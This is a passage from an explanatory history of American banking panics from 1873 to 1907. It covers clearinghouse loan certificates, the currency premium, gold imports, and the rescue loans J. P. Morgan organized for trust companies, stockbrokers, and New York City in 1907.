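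Brokers soon sold currency for checks at a premium, which peaked at 4 to 5 percent on August 8 and 9. At 4 percent, an employer who needed $1,000 in cash for wages paid $1,040 in checks. $1,000 in checks would have been enough on September 2, when the banks lifted their restrictions, so he paid $40 to have the cash about 25 days early. That is equivalent to an interest rate of 58 percent a year, compared with the 6 percent a year that banks paid one another to put off their own debts.

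The premium also brought in new cash, which no arrangement among the banks could have done. Gorton and Tallman explain how. Under the gold standard, a British pound bought gold worth $4.87 in the United States. An importer could pay $4.87 in checks for a pound, buy gold in London and ship it to New York. At a 4 percent premium, he could sell the gold for $5.06 in checks. Shipping cost about 3 cents, so he made about 16 cents, or more than 3 percent, in two or three weeks.

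Nearly $14 million of gold arrived in the second week of August, and the country imported about $40.6 million over the whole month. By August 26 the premium on currency had fallen to about 1 percent. The suspension thus helped attract the gold that allowed the banks to end it, and the people who had to buy currency at a premium bore the cost.

### Small notes for the public

In 1893, some clearinghouses outside New York issued certificates in small denominations, which people could spend in shops when they could not get banknotes. New York's certificates stayed within the clearinghouse, but its members' certified checks, which other members accepted in clearing, also partly substituted for banknotes that year.

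The legality of clearinghouse loan certificates was doubtful. Congress had put a 10 percent tax on notes issued by state banks to drive private money out of circulation. The banker James Cannon argued that the certificates escaped the tax because they could not circulate outside the clearinghouse, and the Comptroller regarded them as mere "duebills" between banks. In 1895 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania found nothing unlawful in certificates that the Philadelphia clearinghouse had issued to its members.

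None of these arguments applies to a note that a shopkeeper accepts from a customer. Yale New Bagehot reports that several later writers considered the scrip clearly illegal. But the authorities helped, as they had with suspension, by not enforcing the law. They neither prosecuted the clearinghouses nor collected the tax, which would have cost an issuer $10 for every $100 of scrip.

### Did secrecy and joint liability restore confidence?

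Gorton and Tallman argue that depositors who had rushed to withdraw their money were willing to put it back weeks later because the clearinghouse had led them to judge the banks as a group rather than individually. It withheld each bank's weekly figures, kept the names of borrowing banks secret and made all members liable for the certificates. It also examined doubtful banks in private and published only the verdict. During a suspension, the currency premium measured how far people trusted the group, and the banks resumed cash payments once the premium had fallen to zero.

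The clearinghouse's published findings could differ sharply from what its examiners thought. In November 1881, during a calm year, it certified the Tradesmen's National Bank as "entirely sound and its capital unimpaired", and the public's alarm subsided. Five days later, its committee recorded that many of the bank's assets were weak and that it had warned the officers of eventual disaster unless they reformed. Such examinations were rare in panics. Gorton and Tallman list 13 in the five panics from 1873 to 1907, and five of those examinations concerned banks outside the clearinghouse.

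The clearinghouse did not always keep borrowers' names secret. In 1884 it publicly recommended an advance to the Metropolitan. In November 1890 it told the *New York Times* which three banks it had helped on the first day. Soon afterwards it told the paper that the Bank of North America had borrowed $900,000, the Mechanics and Traders' $500,000 and the North River Bank $95,000. State examiners closed the North River Bank on November 12. The clearinghouse examined the other two and declared them sound within days, and both survived the panic.

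Gorton and Tallman acknowledge the disclosures of 1890. They claim strict secrecy only for the severe panics, and suggest that the clearinghouse could relax its rules when the system as a whole was not in danger. This may be right, but it makes the value of secrecy hard to test, because the clearinghouse named borrowers of certificates only when the danger was limited. Bankers certainly feared exposure. In 1890 some large banks agreed to apply for certificates they did not need, so that applying would not be taken as a sign of weakness. But too much secrecy could cause alarm. In August 1893 the Philadelphia clearinghouse would not reveal even the total it had issued, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* complained that "secrecy only arouses suspicion".

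The claim about joint liability is weaker. The guarantee Gorton and Tallman describe covered the certificates, which were a small part of what the members owed. It gave a depositor no claim on the other members if his bank failed. Gorton and Tallman themselves note that even the certified checks people exchanged for currency carried no explicit guarantee.

They nevertheless read the premium as the market's estimate of the chance that the clearinghouse would fail, which they put at 80 percent at its peak. At a premium of 5 percent, $1.05 in checks bought $1.00 in cash, so the owner of the checks gave up 4.8 percent of their value. An 80 percent chance of failure explains that discount only if people expected to lose about 6 cents on the dollar if the clearinghouse failed. If they expected to lose 50 cents, the same discount implies a chance of less than 10 percent. An employer with wages to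 pay might also have bought cash at a premium even if he had no doubts about the banks. In 1893 the *New York Tribune* reported that people were scrambling for small bills.

The dates don't settle the matter either. In 1873 the premium reached zero on October 23, nine days before the banks resumed cash payments. In 1893 both happened on September 2. For 1907, Gorton and Tallman date the end of the premium to December 28 and resumption to January 1, but their weekly table still shows a small premium in the week ending January 4. Nobody pays extra for currency once banks hand it over at face value, so the premium was bound to disappear by the time payments resumed.

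They also compared weekly changes in the premium with weekly changes in the members' cash reserves, using 22 observations from the three suspensions. When reserves rose by $10 million, the premium tended to fall by about 0.8 percentage points. This fits their view that depositors regained confidence as the banks regained cash, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that currency became cheaper because there was more of it.

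### When large banks behaved like a central bank

Moen and Tallman used the loan committee's minutes to see which banks borrowed in each panic. In both 1884 and 1890, four of the six largest members took out no certificates. They accepted certificates from weaker banks, and in doing so lent to those banks much as a central bank would.

In 1893 four of the six largest banks borrowed, led by the First National Bank with $4 million. The six took 27 percent of the certificates, about equal to their share of the members' capital and surplus. Some smaller banks borrowed more for their size. Chase National took certificates worth 118 percent of its capital and surplus, and Mercantile National took 125 percent. Some of these banks may have accepted more certificates than they issued and so been net lenders, but the large banks were no longer supporting a few weak ones.

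Moen and Tallman find little sign in any of the panics of the united effort that Cannon described. The clearinghouse could not make a bank borrow, so the total borrowed depended on which banks chose to apply and what collateral they had. By some estimates, banks used only 60 to 75 percent of the certificates they took out.

This helps explain why prompt action worked in 1884 and 1890 but not in 1893. In the first two panics, a few members were in trouble and the rest had enough spare cash to support them, but in 1893 cash was leaving the whole city, and banks that might have rescued others needed it themselves.

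### Who bore the cost, and whether risky banks gained

In 1893, 503 banks failed across the country, but none belonged to the New York clearinghouse. Failures spread between banks that did business with each other. Cotter and Rousseau found in *Correspondent Banking, Systematic Risk, and the Panic of 1893* (2022) that a bank was more likely to fail if its correspondent, or a bank that used it as a correspondent, had failed.

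Banks outside the clearinghouse depended on members even to collect their checks. The National Bank of Deposit in New York cleared through a member, the Seaboard National Bank, which gave notice in May 1893 that it would stop. After inspecting the National Bank of Deposit's assets for two hours, a clearinghouse committee recommended that it close, though the committee thought depositors would probably be paid in full. Suspension kept cash in the city banks by denying it to country banks that might need it more. In August country banks in Pennsylvania complained that Philadelphia's banks would neither send them currency nor promise to send any if a run began.

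Clearinghouse members had a better chance of surviving withdrawals, but Hoag (2011), in *Clearinghouse membership and deposit contraction during the Panic of 1893*, found that membership did little to reduce the deposits New York banks lost that year, unlike in 1907.

Cautious clearinghouse members had complained since 1873 that they were supporting reckless ones. Hoag's study of several nineteenth-century panics supports only part of this complaint. Banks with lower cash reserves were more likely to be net borrowers of certificates, but capital ratios did not predict which banks were net borrowers. A bank that kept less cash could lend out more of its deposits in good years and then borrow from more careful members in a panic, at a rate fixed for everyone.

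If bankers had come to count on this help, they should have held less cash over time, but Moen and Tallman's figures show no such trend. New York's national banks held cash equal to 15 percent of their net deposits shortly before the panic of 1873, 22 percent in 1884, 18 percent in 1890 and 22 percent in 1893. Banks may have held more cash for other reasons, including that they remembered nearly running out in 1873, so these averages cannot rule out moral hazard at particular banks.

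## October and November 1907: the loans J. P. Morgan organized

In October 1907 the worst runs hit trust companies, bank-like firms that mostly stayed outside the New York clearinghouse, which had no duty to help them. They held cash equal to about 5 percent of their deposits, compared with 25 percent at national banks. Holding less cash let them pay depositors higher interest, and their business more than quadrupled between 1898 and 1906.

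Trust companies also supplied credit that stockbrokers needed every morning, as Moen and Tallman explain in *The Panic of 1907*. A broker who wanted to buy $100,000 of shares needed the money before he had shares to pledge, and the law barred national banks from lending to him without collateral. So he borrowed from a trust company, bought the shares, pledged them to a national bank for a call loan, and repaid the trust company by the end of the day. If trust companies had to save their cash for depositors, brokers could not get the first loan.

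### From a copper speculation to the Knickerbocker

F. Augustus Heinze, the founder of the mining company United Copper, and his brothers secretly bought up its shares. They believed that certain brokers had sold the stock short, meaning they had sold borrowed shares that they would have to buy back. If the Heinzes controlled the supply, they could charge these brokers almost any price. The attempt failed, and *A Failure of Regulation* (Hansen, 2014) reports that the shares fell from over $59 to $10. By October 16 Heinze and his associate Charles Morse had lost heavily, and depositors began withdrawing their money from the banks the two men controlled.

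The clearinghouse protected these banks because they were members. It aided the Mercantile National Bank on October 17 and two more banks on October 19. It announced that its examiners had found the Heinze banks solvent, and it forced out Heinze, Morse and the managers. The runs then stopped. The banks' published figures gave little reason for alarm. *How J. P. Morgan Picked the Winners and Losers in the Panic* (Moen and Rodgers 2022) compares five of the Heinze and Morse banks with seven others of similar size. The five had slightly less cash (13 percent of assets against 15) but more equity (23 percent against 17).

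On Friday, October 18, news broke that Charles Barney, president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, was an associate of Morse. The Knickerbocker had about $60 million in deposits. On Sunday Barney went to J. P. Morgan's home, but Morgan refused to see him. On Monday the National Bank of Commerce, which cleared the Knickerbocker's checks and had been lending it money to meet withdrawals, asked the clearinghouse for a loan on the Knickerbocker's behalf. The clearinghouse replied that it helped only its own members. Moen and Tallman write that the Knickerbocker was not a member, but *A Vote of No Confidence*, a chapter of Robert Bruner and Sean Carr's history of the panic, says it had been one of three trust company members and had met the reserve requirements.

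The Knickerbocker's directors dismissed Barney the same day, and the National Bank of Commerce announced that it would stop clearing the company's checks. Morgan asked Benjamin Strong, a vice president at Bankers Trust, to examine the books, but Strong had too little time to tell whether the company was solvent. Morgan declined to lend. On Tuesday, October 22, after depositors had withdrawn nearly $8 million, the Knickerbocker closed its doors.

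### The trust companies refuse, and three bankers lend

That day Morgan's partner George Perkins tried to get the presidents of the other trust companies to organize a common defense. According to American Heritage's *A Lion In The Street*, a narrative that draws on Perkins's recollections, none would call a meeting for fear that people would think his own company was weak. In the evening Morgan's group met the Treasury secretary, George Cortelyou, who agreed to deposit government cash in New York banks. Some newspapers then quoted Perkins as calling the Trust Company of America "the chief sore point", though he later denied singling it out. Depositors were waiting outside when the company opened on October 23.

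According to USGenNet's *The Panic of 1907*, the company had $42 million of demand deposits from 12,000 depositors and a cash reserve of $3.2 million. The Lincoln Trust Company, the next to suffer a run, had about 8,000 depositors, $16 million of deposits and $1.1 million of cash. Both held less than 8 cents in cash for each dollar that depositors could demand.

Morgan called the trust company presidents to his office for 12:30 p.m. Some of them had never met. He proposed that they rescue the Trust Company of America together, and nobody spoke. When he tried again, the heads of the largest companies said that its troubles were none of their business. Meanwhile Oakleigh Thorne, the president of the Trust Company of America, kept sending word of how much cash it had left. It had $1.2 million at 1:00, $500,000 at 1:45 and $180,000 at 2:15.

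Morgan left the trust company presidents arguing and asked his examiners whether the Trust Company of America was solvent. They had not finished their examination but thought it probably was. Morgan, George Baker of the First National Bank and James Stillman of the National City Bank agreed to supply cash until closing time at three. The company sent over securities as collateral, and the bankers sent back money every few minutes. In the introduction to *Before the Fed* (2025), Moen and Rodgers put these first loans to the Trust Company of America and the Lincoln Trust Company at $3 million, lent at the going rate for call loans.

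Late that evening the other trust companies agreed to a $10 million fund, but only after Cortelyou had allowed the banks to lend them government deposits for it. The money was almost gone by the next night.

### Cash for the stock exchange and the city

On October 24 the highest rate on call loans reached 100 percent a year, and at times nobody would lend even at that rate. Early in the afternoon the president of the stock exchange told Morgan that the exchange would have to close. Morgan assembled the city's leading bankers at two o'clock and asked for $25 million within about ten minutes. Stillman offered $5 million, others followed, and by 2:16 they had pledged the full sum. The bankers auctioned the money to brokers on the floor of the exchange, at up to 60 percent a year, against securities whose prices were falling. Brokers took $18 million in half an hour. At 60 percent, borrowing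 $100,000 for one night cost a broker about $164, far less than bankruptcy would have.

The next day brokers ran short of money again, as the trust companies called in their loans. Morgan asked the bank presidents for another $15 million, but many of them thought their reserves were already too low. American Heritage says he got $13 million, while Moen and Rodgers give the figure as $10 million, lent at 35 percent. Morgan also warned speculators not to drive prices down and persuaded the exchange to stop accepting orders financed with borrowed money. On October 26 the clearinghouse began issuing loan certificates, and its members restricted cash payments.

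New York City asked for help next. It had failed to sell its debt that summer and was in danger of missing its payroll. On October 28 Morgan agreed to organize a loan of $30 million at 6 percent, secured by revenue the city expected to collect. Because cash was scarce, he financed the city's notes with clearinghouse certificates backed by the First National and National City banks. In return, city officials had to promise to reform the city's finances.

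### Moore & Schley, and the bargain of November 6

Meanwhile, the runs on the Trust Company of America and the Lincoln continued. Both trust companies paid out as slowly as they could, sometimes serving only three customers in a day. On Friday, November 1, Morgan learned that a large brokerage firm, Moore & Schley, was close to failure.

Moore & Schley had financed a group that bought control of the Tennessee Coal & Iron Company, taking the shares as collateral. It had then pledged the same shares to banks for its own loans, which were now falling due. The firm needed about $25 million. The shares were quoted at about $130, but hardly anyone traded them. If the banks had seized and sold them, the price would probably have dropped by at least $50 or $60, leaving both the firm and its lenders with heavy losses. Fire sales of this kind had threatened the whole market in October.

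A lawyer for the group proposed that the United States Steel Corporation, which Morgan dominated, buy the company with U.S. Steel bonds, so that nobody would have to raise $25 million in cash. Moore & Schley would exchange shares it could not sell quickly for bonds that the public trusted, which it could then sell to pay its debts.

U.S. Steel's finance committee disliked the idea. One member, Henry Frick, argued that Tennessee Coal & Iron's production costs were too high. On Saturday the committee offered either $90 a share or a loan of $5 million, and the brokers turned down both as too little to save them. On Sunday, after hearing about a new rail mill, the committee agreed to pay $100 a share in bonds valued at 84 cents on the dollar, or about $119 of bonds at face value for each share. The committee required that President Theodore Roosevelt approve the deal, that it save Moore & Schley,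 and that someone settle the problem of the two trust companies.

Roosevelt's approval on Monday removed the fear of an antitrust suit. The approval cost the government no money, like the letters that had allowed the Bank of England to exceed its legal limit on banknotes.

The two trust companies were harder to rescue. Perkins asked the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller to pledge half of a $40 million fund that would cover all their remaining deposits, but Rockefeller declined. Morgan's group then decided that the other trust companies should raise $20 million, and used U.S. Steel's condition to make them agree. If they refused, the steel deal would collapse, Moore & Schley would fail, and no trust company would be safe in the panic that followed.

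The threat removed a company's incentive to hold back. In the earlier example of ten banks, a bank that refuses while the others pay saves 1.2 and still avoids a loss of 3. But if the rescue goes ahead only when every bank joins, a bank that refuses saves 1.2 and loses 3.

On Tuesday night, November 5, Morgan gathered the parties in separate rooms of his library, and his associates went from room to room pressing for a settlement. At about three in the morning, the parties agreed that the trust companies would lend the money and that the two struggling companies would place 66 percent of their stock under the control of a committee of trust company presidents. Later that day the lines of depositors began to move.

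The trust companies raised only $14 million of the $20 million pledged that night, according to Moen and Rodgers in Financial History (2026). Morgan assembled a group of banks to provide the other $6 million, and four of them temporarily backed out. The loan took almost a year to repay, while most crisis loans took no more than 90 days. The trust companies may have fallen short partly because the ultimatum lost its force once the steel deal had gone through.

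The table lists the main loans. Moen and Rodgers give $25 million for Moore & Schley in their 2022 study and $18 million in their 2025 book.

| Date | Borrower | Size | Yearly interest | Security | Who provided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 23 | Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust, to pay depositors | $3 million | Call loan rate | Securities | Morgan, First National, National City |
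| October 24 | Stockbrokers, to settle trades | $25 million | Up to 60% | Securities | New York banks |
| October 25 | Stockbrokers | $10 million (or $13 million) | 35% | Securities | New York banks |
| October 28 | New York City, for running costs | $30 million | 6% | Expected city revenue | Banks, through clearinghouse certificates |
| November 6 | Trust Company of America and Lincoln Trust | $20 million | 6% | Collateral, with control of the companies' stock | Trust companies $14 million, banks $6 million |
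| November 6 | Moore & Schley, to meet bank loans | $18 million or $25 million | 6% | Tennessee Coal & Iron shares, exchanged for bonds | U.S. Steel |

### Why the trust companies would not help one another

Members of the clearinghouse had been lending to one another in panics for almost half a century. New York's trust companies would not do so until Morgan forced them, although a rescue seemed to be in their common interest. Bruner and Carr, in Financial History (2023), explain this with the economist Mancur Olson's theory, from *The Logic of Collective Action*, that the larger and more varied a group is, the harder it is for its members to act together.

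The trust companies differed most in their customers. According to Hansen's *Trust Companies in the Panic of 1907* (2011), the traditional ones held a few large deposits from businesses, while those uptown had many household depositors. Depositors ran mainly on the uptown companies. Hansen found no evidence that these companies had been badly managed or had held unusually risky assets. He blames the runs on false rumors and the kind of deposits the companies took. The Trust Company of America had its head office on Wall Street, but it too advertised for personal accounts and had thousands of small depositors.

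If Hansen is right, some of the presidents who refused had less to gain from stopping the run, because a company with a few large corporate depositors could reasonably expect to escape it. These presidents were therefore not free riding in the strict sense. In the ten-bank example, they would be like banks that stood to lose only 1 if the eleventh failed, and so would not pay 1.2 to save it even if all the others did. Some of the presidents seem to have thought this way, since they told Morgan that a wider panic would give weak companies only what they deserved. But the trust companies had helped bring the stock exchange close to shutting down by calling in their loans, and those that lent heavily to brokers could not have escaped the effects of a shutdown.

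Other studies have suggested that ties to Morgan and his circle mattered more than the type of customer. Bruner and Carr tested this using changes in deposits at Manhattan trust companies and found that the changes depended on the companies' business model. However, Moen and Rodgers cite a study of stock prices by Fohlin and Lu, which found that trust companies connected with Morgan recovered faster and more fully. Both findings may be correct, since depositors could have decided whether to withdraw based on the kind of company, while shareholders valued access to Morgan.

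The trust companies also lacked the clearinghouse's means of overcoming such differences. They had formed an association in 1904, but it did not examine their books or issue certificates. Unlike a clearinghouse member, a trust company that refused to help did not risk expulsion. Its president also had good reason to keep its cash, since its reserves were small and it might face the next run.

Morgan could at least call a meeting without arousing suspicion. The presidents, who had been afraid to call one on Tuesday, came readily on Wednesday at his invitation. But it took two more weeks and the threat to the steel deal to get a lasting commitment of money from them.

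### How Morgan put a loan together

Moen and Rodgers (2026) reconstruct Morgan's method from his firm's syndicate books, which list the size of its deals, the participants and often the price. They describe a syndicate as a temporary alliance of investors who pooled their money for one transaction, usually the sale of a company's bonds, and then disbanded. Morgan had used syndicates for most of his career, and he organized his emergency loans in much the same way, only faster.

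Morgan could choose partners from anywhere in finance, including investment banks, insurance companies, rich individuals and foreigners, while the clearinghouse could draw only on its member banks. In a crisis he relied above all on the First National and National City banks, whose leaders he knew well and who could commit large sums within minutes. He also liked to include people who understood the borrower's business, such as gold shippers in his 1895 loan to the Treasury and the trust company presidents in 1907.

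Before lending, Morgan usually sent someone to examine the applicant's books. He and others set up at least six committees to do this, all reporting to Morgan, Baker and Stillman. There was rarely time for a proper audit. Strong's committee had about four hours to examine the Trust Company of America, and the men examining Moore & Schley also had too little time.

Unlike the clearinghouse, Morgan could not compel anyone to lend, so he had to make lending profitable. According to Financial History (2026), his interest rates rose with the risk. When good collateral was available, his emergency loans carried about 6 percent, the prevailing rate on safe lending in a crisis. When there was no time to secure collateral, or its value was falling, as at the stock exchange, he let borrowers bid for the money. Bagehot also recommended a very high rate, but he wanted the lender to supply as much as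 sound borrowers asked for. Morgan could lend only what his partners would provide, and on October 25 they offered less than he requested.

When profit was not enough of an incentive, Morgan set deadlines and issued ultimatums. Bruner and Carr's chapter *Modern Medici* quotes Strong's later recollection that on one of these nights Morgan intended everyone to stay until the end.

Morgan put in very little money himself. Newspapers guessed that he and his firm had contributed $50 million, but the syndicate books record just two direct pledges: $1 million on October 28, for the Trust Company of America, and $512,500 on November 6, as part of the banks' share of the trust company loan. These pledges came to less than 2 percent of the roughly $96 million that Moen and Rodgers estimate he organized. Their total includes the banks' $6 million of the November trust company loan but not the trust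 companies' own $14 million, which would raise it to about $110 million and make Morgan's share smaller.

### Whom he saved, and why

Five borrowers besides the stock exchange asked Morgan for help, and Moen and Rodgers found that all five had taken part in his earlier syndicates. Four had been good partners. Thorne of the Trust Company of America, who was also linked to the Lincoln, had helped a Morgan railroad acquire an important stretch of line. New York City and Moore & Schley had taken part in profitable bond issues.

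The Knickerbocker was the only applicant Morgan refused. In 1901 Barney had led a syndicate to finance Pacific Packing & Navigation, a company meant to dominate salmon canning on the Pacific coast. His offering circular indicated that the largest rival was expected to join. After the investors had committed their money, he revealed that it would not. The rival started a price war, the new company failed within two years, and Morgan lost $217,184 of the $500,000 he had put in. The syndicate was one of only ten that lost money, out of nearly 200 from 1901 to 1907.

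Morgan's decisions were more consistent with this history than with his committees' advice. He refused to help the Knickerbocker although a committee of its directors judged it solvent, and he pushed through the purchase that saved Moore & Schley over the opposition of U.S. Steel's finance committee.

Moen and Rodgers conclude that Morgan relied mainly on his past experience with applicants when deciding whom to help. Their evidence is thin, consisting of a handful of applicants and one refusal. It is not surprising that the applicants had been in his syndicates, which had included hundreds of banks, trust companies and wealthy individuals over thirty years. His decisions support the conclusion better, because he helped every partner he had done well with and refused the one who had cost him money.

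This could have been favoritism, a grudge, or good judgment. A banker who had already misled his investors was a poor source on the state of his own company, and there was no time to check. *Before the Fed, J.P. Morgan WAS America's Central Bank* (Bruner, 2026) gives a different reason. A banker working with Morgan told reporters that the Knickerbocker lacked marketable collateral and might use up a large part of the money available for everyone.

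Two details count against the idea that Morgan refused the Knickerbocker simply because of a grudge against Barney. The directors removed Barney before the company closed, and Morgan still did not lend. Morgan also owned some of the company's stock, so he stood to lose money if it failed. He may have treated Thorne's request differently partly because he had by then seen what the failure of a large trust company would do, which no one had seen when the Knickerbocker applied.

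But solvency cannot explain every decision. By early November Morgan's examiners considered the Trust Company of America completely sound but thought the Lincoln might be as much as $1 million short of what it owed its depositors, yet Morgan saved both. Perkins later said that his colleagues had no use for the management of either company and knew both "ought to be closed", but kept them open to prevent runs on others. The rescues served Morgan's interests as well as the public's, since his business depended on the stock exchange and on the banks that the panic threatened.

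Moen and Rodgers looked for signs that investors expected Morgan to favor his own clients. They compared the yields of 22 railroad bonds, half of them underwritten by Morgan's firm, over 43 weeks from July 1907. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. In the three months after the last rescue announcement, yields on the riskier bonds underwritten by Morgan's firm averaged 0.16 percentage points higher than before, after allowing for credit conditions, while yields on other bankers' riskier bonds averaged 0.36 points higher. Among safer bonds there was hardly any difference.

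The result is only weak evidence that investors counted on Morgan to rescue his clients. Among the riskier bonds, the other bankers' yielded about 6 percent on average and Morgan's about 5, so investors already considered Morgan's safer, and the riskiest bonds tend to fall furthest in a panic. When Moen and Rodgers put all the riskier bonds into a single test, the extra effect of Morgan's name after the announcements was significant only at the 10 percent level.

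Critics later accused Morgan of causing the panic or using it to monopolize finance. Bruner and Carr found no archival evidence of either. His firm earned interest on its loans, and U.S. Steel gained valuable coal and ore, though its own finance committee had doubted that the purchase was worthwhile. But Morgan's firm recorded a loss of $21.5 million for 1907, which wiped out almost all its earnings from the previous three years. None of the rescue loans seems large enough to explain the loss, and much of it may have been a fall in the value of securities the firm still held. If so, Morgan resembled the bank in the earlier example that would have paid for the whole rescue because it had so much at stake, but he persuaded others to pay for most of it.

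Morgan's refusal to lend to the Knickerbocker may have been a serious mistake. Moen and Rodgers speculate that if he had trusted its directors and lent to it, the runs on other trust companies might never have begun. The Knickerbocker reopened on March 26, 1908, but by Moen and Tallman's account it did so only after receiving $2.4 million of new capital, so its recovery does not prove that it was sound in October 1907. A loan large enough to reassure its depositors might also have had to cover much of their $60 million in deposits, far more than the bankers raised for the stock exchange in two days.

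## 1907 to 1914: what ended the panic, and why a central bank followed

Runs on the Trust Company of America and the Lincoln Trust eased after the settlement of November 6, but New York's banks did not resume normal cash payments until January 1, 1908. Morgan's loans were only one of several kinds of help, although public discussion of the panic centered on him and his circle. Cash stayed scarce for weeks after the last of those loans.

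### How much each rescuer supplied

Moen and Rodgers compared the total in Morgan's syndicate books with estimates that Sprague published in 1910.

| Source of help | Amount | Added to the money supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Loans organized by Morgan | $96 million | No |
| Clearinghouse certificates used between banks, nationwide | $208 million | No |
| Clearinghouse notes for the public, outside New York | $250 million | No, though people spent them like cash |
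| Gold | $90 million | Yes |
| Treasury deposits | $73 million | Yes |
| Banknotes | $52 million | Yes |
| Silver | $5 million | Yes |

Morgan's figure includes help that involved no cash. Banks financed the $30 million loan to New York City with clearinghouse certificates, so the table probably includes it twice. Moore & Schley, which accounts for another $25 million, received bonds in exchange for shares. The remaining $41 million went to stockbrokers and the two trust companies.

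Estimates of the Treasury's contribution differ. Bruner and Carr, in *Financial History*, put Treasury Secretary Cortelyou's deposits in national banks across the country at $54 million to $64 million, of which seven large New York banks received at most $34 million. Since New York's large banks also put up most of the cash for Morgan's loans, government deposits could have covered much of the $41 million he lent, though nobody can match a particular deposit to a particular loan. Bruner and Carr suggest that Morgan's loans may have mattered more than their size implies, because they went straight to firms in distress, while Cortelyou relied on the national banks to direct his deposits to the best use. The Treasury had also spent almost all of its available budget surplus by October 25, according to Tallman (2012) in *The Panic of 1907*.

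*Liquidity Creation without a Lender of Last Resort* (Tallman and Moen, 2007) repeats cash-flow figures that the economist Maurice Muhleman compiled in 1908. Between October 19 and December 31, 1907, New York's national banks gained about $46 million from the Treasury, $85 million from gold imports and $20 million from new notes of their own. Yet their reserves fell by $24 million, so about $175 million must have left them. Much of it went to country banks, which were hoarding cash. Loans that moved money within New York could not replace it.

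### Certificates as a bridge to imported gold

The New York clearinghouse did not authorize loan certificates until October 26, four days after the Knickerbocker closed. Sprague considered this delay the clearinghouse's most serious error of the panic. Wicker argues that certificates would have supplied the credit brokers needed. Tallman calls the money pools bankers raised for the stock exchange inefficient and clumsy compared with certificates. If they are right, Morgan was partly making up for the clearinghouse's delay.

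The six largest national banks made just over half the loans of the city's national banks, but took $53 million of the $74 million of certificates issued to national banks. State-chartered banks took roughly another $10 million. One of the six, the Hanover, took none, probably because its president chaired the committee that decided on the issue. Between August 22 and December 3, the six banks lost about $27 million of cash, roughly half of what they borrowed, and increased their loans by more than $40 million. In 1873 and 1893, by contrast, the clearinghouse banks' lending had shrunk.

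Tallman and Moen conclude that the big banks deliberately borrowed more than they needed in order to supply the whole New York money market. But these banks also had private reasons to borrow extra. Nearly a third of their loans were call loans, which would have lost value if the stock market had collapsed. They also held almost 80 percent of the money that other banks kept with the city's national banks, and could not know how much of it those banks would withdraw. They might have taken extra certificates as a precaution. The figures also cover only the certificates each bank took out, not those it accepted from others, and Hoag's work on earlier panics shows that this omission can be misleading.

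Tallman and Moen describe the certificates as "bridge loans" to cover the weeks until gold arrived from abroad. Suppose a bank lent an importer $1 million to buy gold in London. When the importer's checks came back through the clearinghouse, the bank could settle with certificates and keep its cash. Once the gold arrived, the bank could use it to redeem the certificates. At 6 percent, five weeks' interest on the certificates would have been about $5,800. In mid-November, when the currency premium was between 2.5 and 4 percent, $1 million of gold would have brought in an extra $25,000 to $40,000 in checks, before shipping costs.

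The dates fit this account. By November 23, New York had received a net $39 million of gold since mid-October, and its banks' reserves were $54 million below the legal minimum. Certificates peaked at $84.9 million that week. On December 28, total gold imports overtook the certificates outstanding. By January 11, imports had passed $100 million and reserves were above the minimum again.

Evidence from individual banks is weaker. Between December 3 and February 14, the six banks' holdings of gold and silver coin rose by $48.2 million, close to the $53.2 million of certificates they had taken out. At First National and Chase, the two amounts were almost the same. But coin holdings also rose at the Hanover, which had no certificates to redeem, and the banks with the most business from other banks would probably have taken more certificates and received more gold anyway.

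Certificates did not end the panic by themselves. In *The Transmission of the Financial Crisis in 1907*, Tallman and Moen (2014) find that they brought modest but crucial relief, mainly by helping to lower the interest rate on call loans. The currency premium kept rising until the middle of November. The effect of the certificates is hard to isolate because the banks restricted cash payments on the day they authorized them. The largest loss of reserves, about $30 million, came the following week.

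### Gold from France

American firms normally borrowed in London against crops they had not yet shipped, which spread the flow of gold more evenly over the year. In 1907 the Bank of England discouraged this borrowing. It had lost a great deal of gold to the United States in 1906, partly because British insurers had to pay claims after the San Francisco earthquake.

Morgan also tried to draw on European reserves. In *Panic of 1907*, a chapter of their book on him, Moen and Rodgers (2025) count five attempts. Two were meant to strengthen his own firm. In the other three, he tried to draw gold from Paris to relieve shortages at the Bank of England, in New York and in Toronto, with mixed results. He had organized a loan of European gold for the Treasury in 1895, but in 1907 he could not persuade the Bank of France to lend gold to a private syndicate.

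In late November the Bank of France agreed instead to pay for American cotton with American gold coins from its vault. French buyers already owed the money for the cotton, so this was not a rescue loan, but it brought the gold to New York sooner. The Bank benefited too, because the high price of gold in New York was drawing coins out of circulation in France, and the Bank could slow this by supplying gold more cheaply from its reserves.

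In *How the Bank of France Changed U.S. Equity Expectations*, Rodgers and Payne (2014) used an event study to see how investors reacted to the Bank's announcement, comparing price movements around it with those otherwise expected. They found that the announcement coincided with the lasting upturn in American share prices, and that the Bank's decision also affected French financial markets. In *Testing Noyes' Hypothesis*, Rodgers and Payne (2015) note that share prices reached their lowest point in late November rather than in October, when Morgan organized his emergency measures.

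Their counterfactual analysis suggests that the French gold alone would probably not have ended the crisis. They think the announcement may have made investors more optimistic by leading them to expect that the usual autumn gold would arrive faster and make money easier to borrow. The timing supports this explanation but cannot prove it. Gold was already arriving by then and certificates had just peaked, so share prices might have recovered around then without the announcement.

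Trade in securities also brought in gold. Rodgers and Wilson, in *Systemic Risk, Missing Gold Flows and the Panic of 1907*, argue that it drew significant cash from Europe. Many American railroad bonds traded in both New York and London. When trust companies sold bonds to pay their depositors, prices fell in New York, and foreign investors could profit by buying there. Unlike in most fire sales, some of the natural buyers were overseas and not caught in the same run.

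In the last two months of 1907, gold shipments to New York helped relieve the panic there but spread financial strain to London, Paris and Berlin.

### What Morgan's early loans achieved

The best evidence that Morgan's loans helped is the interest rate on call loans. It peaked at 100 percent on the afternoon of October 24, shortly before he announced the $25 million for stockbrokers and two days before the clearinghouse authorized certificates. The stock exchange stayed open, unlike in 1873. Moen and Rodgers suggest that his loans may have mattered more for their timing than their size, because they came early enough to limit contagion.

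According to Tallman and Moen's 2014 paper, the panic had only minor effects outside New York until the city's banks restricted cash payments on October 26. Morgan's loans may have helped confine it until then, but so may the Treasury's deposits, which arrived the same week. Country banks may also have needed time to react, because the Knickerbocker had closed only four days earlier.

Money remained tight after Morgan's rescues ended. Call loan rates averaged 10.9 percent from November 8 to January 24, up from 9.6 percent over the previous four months, even though the earlier period included the October peak.

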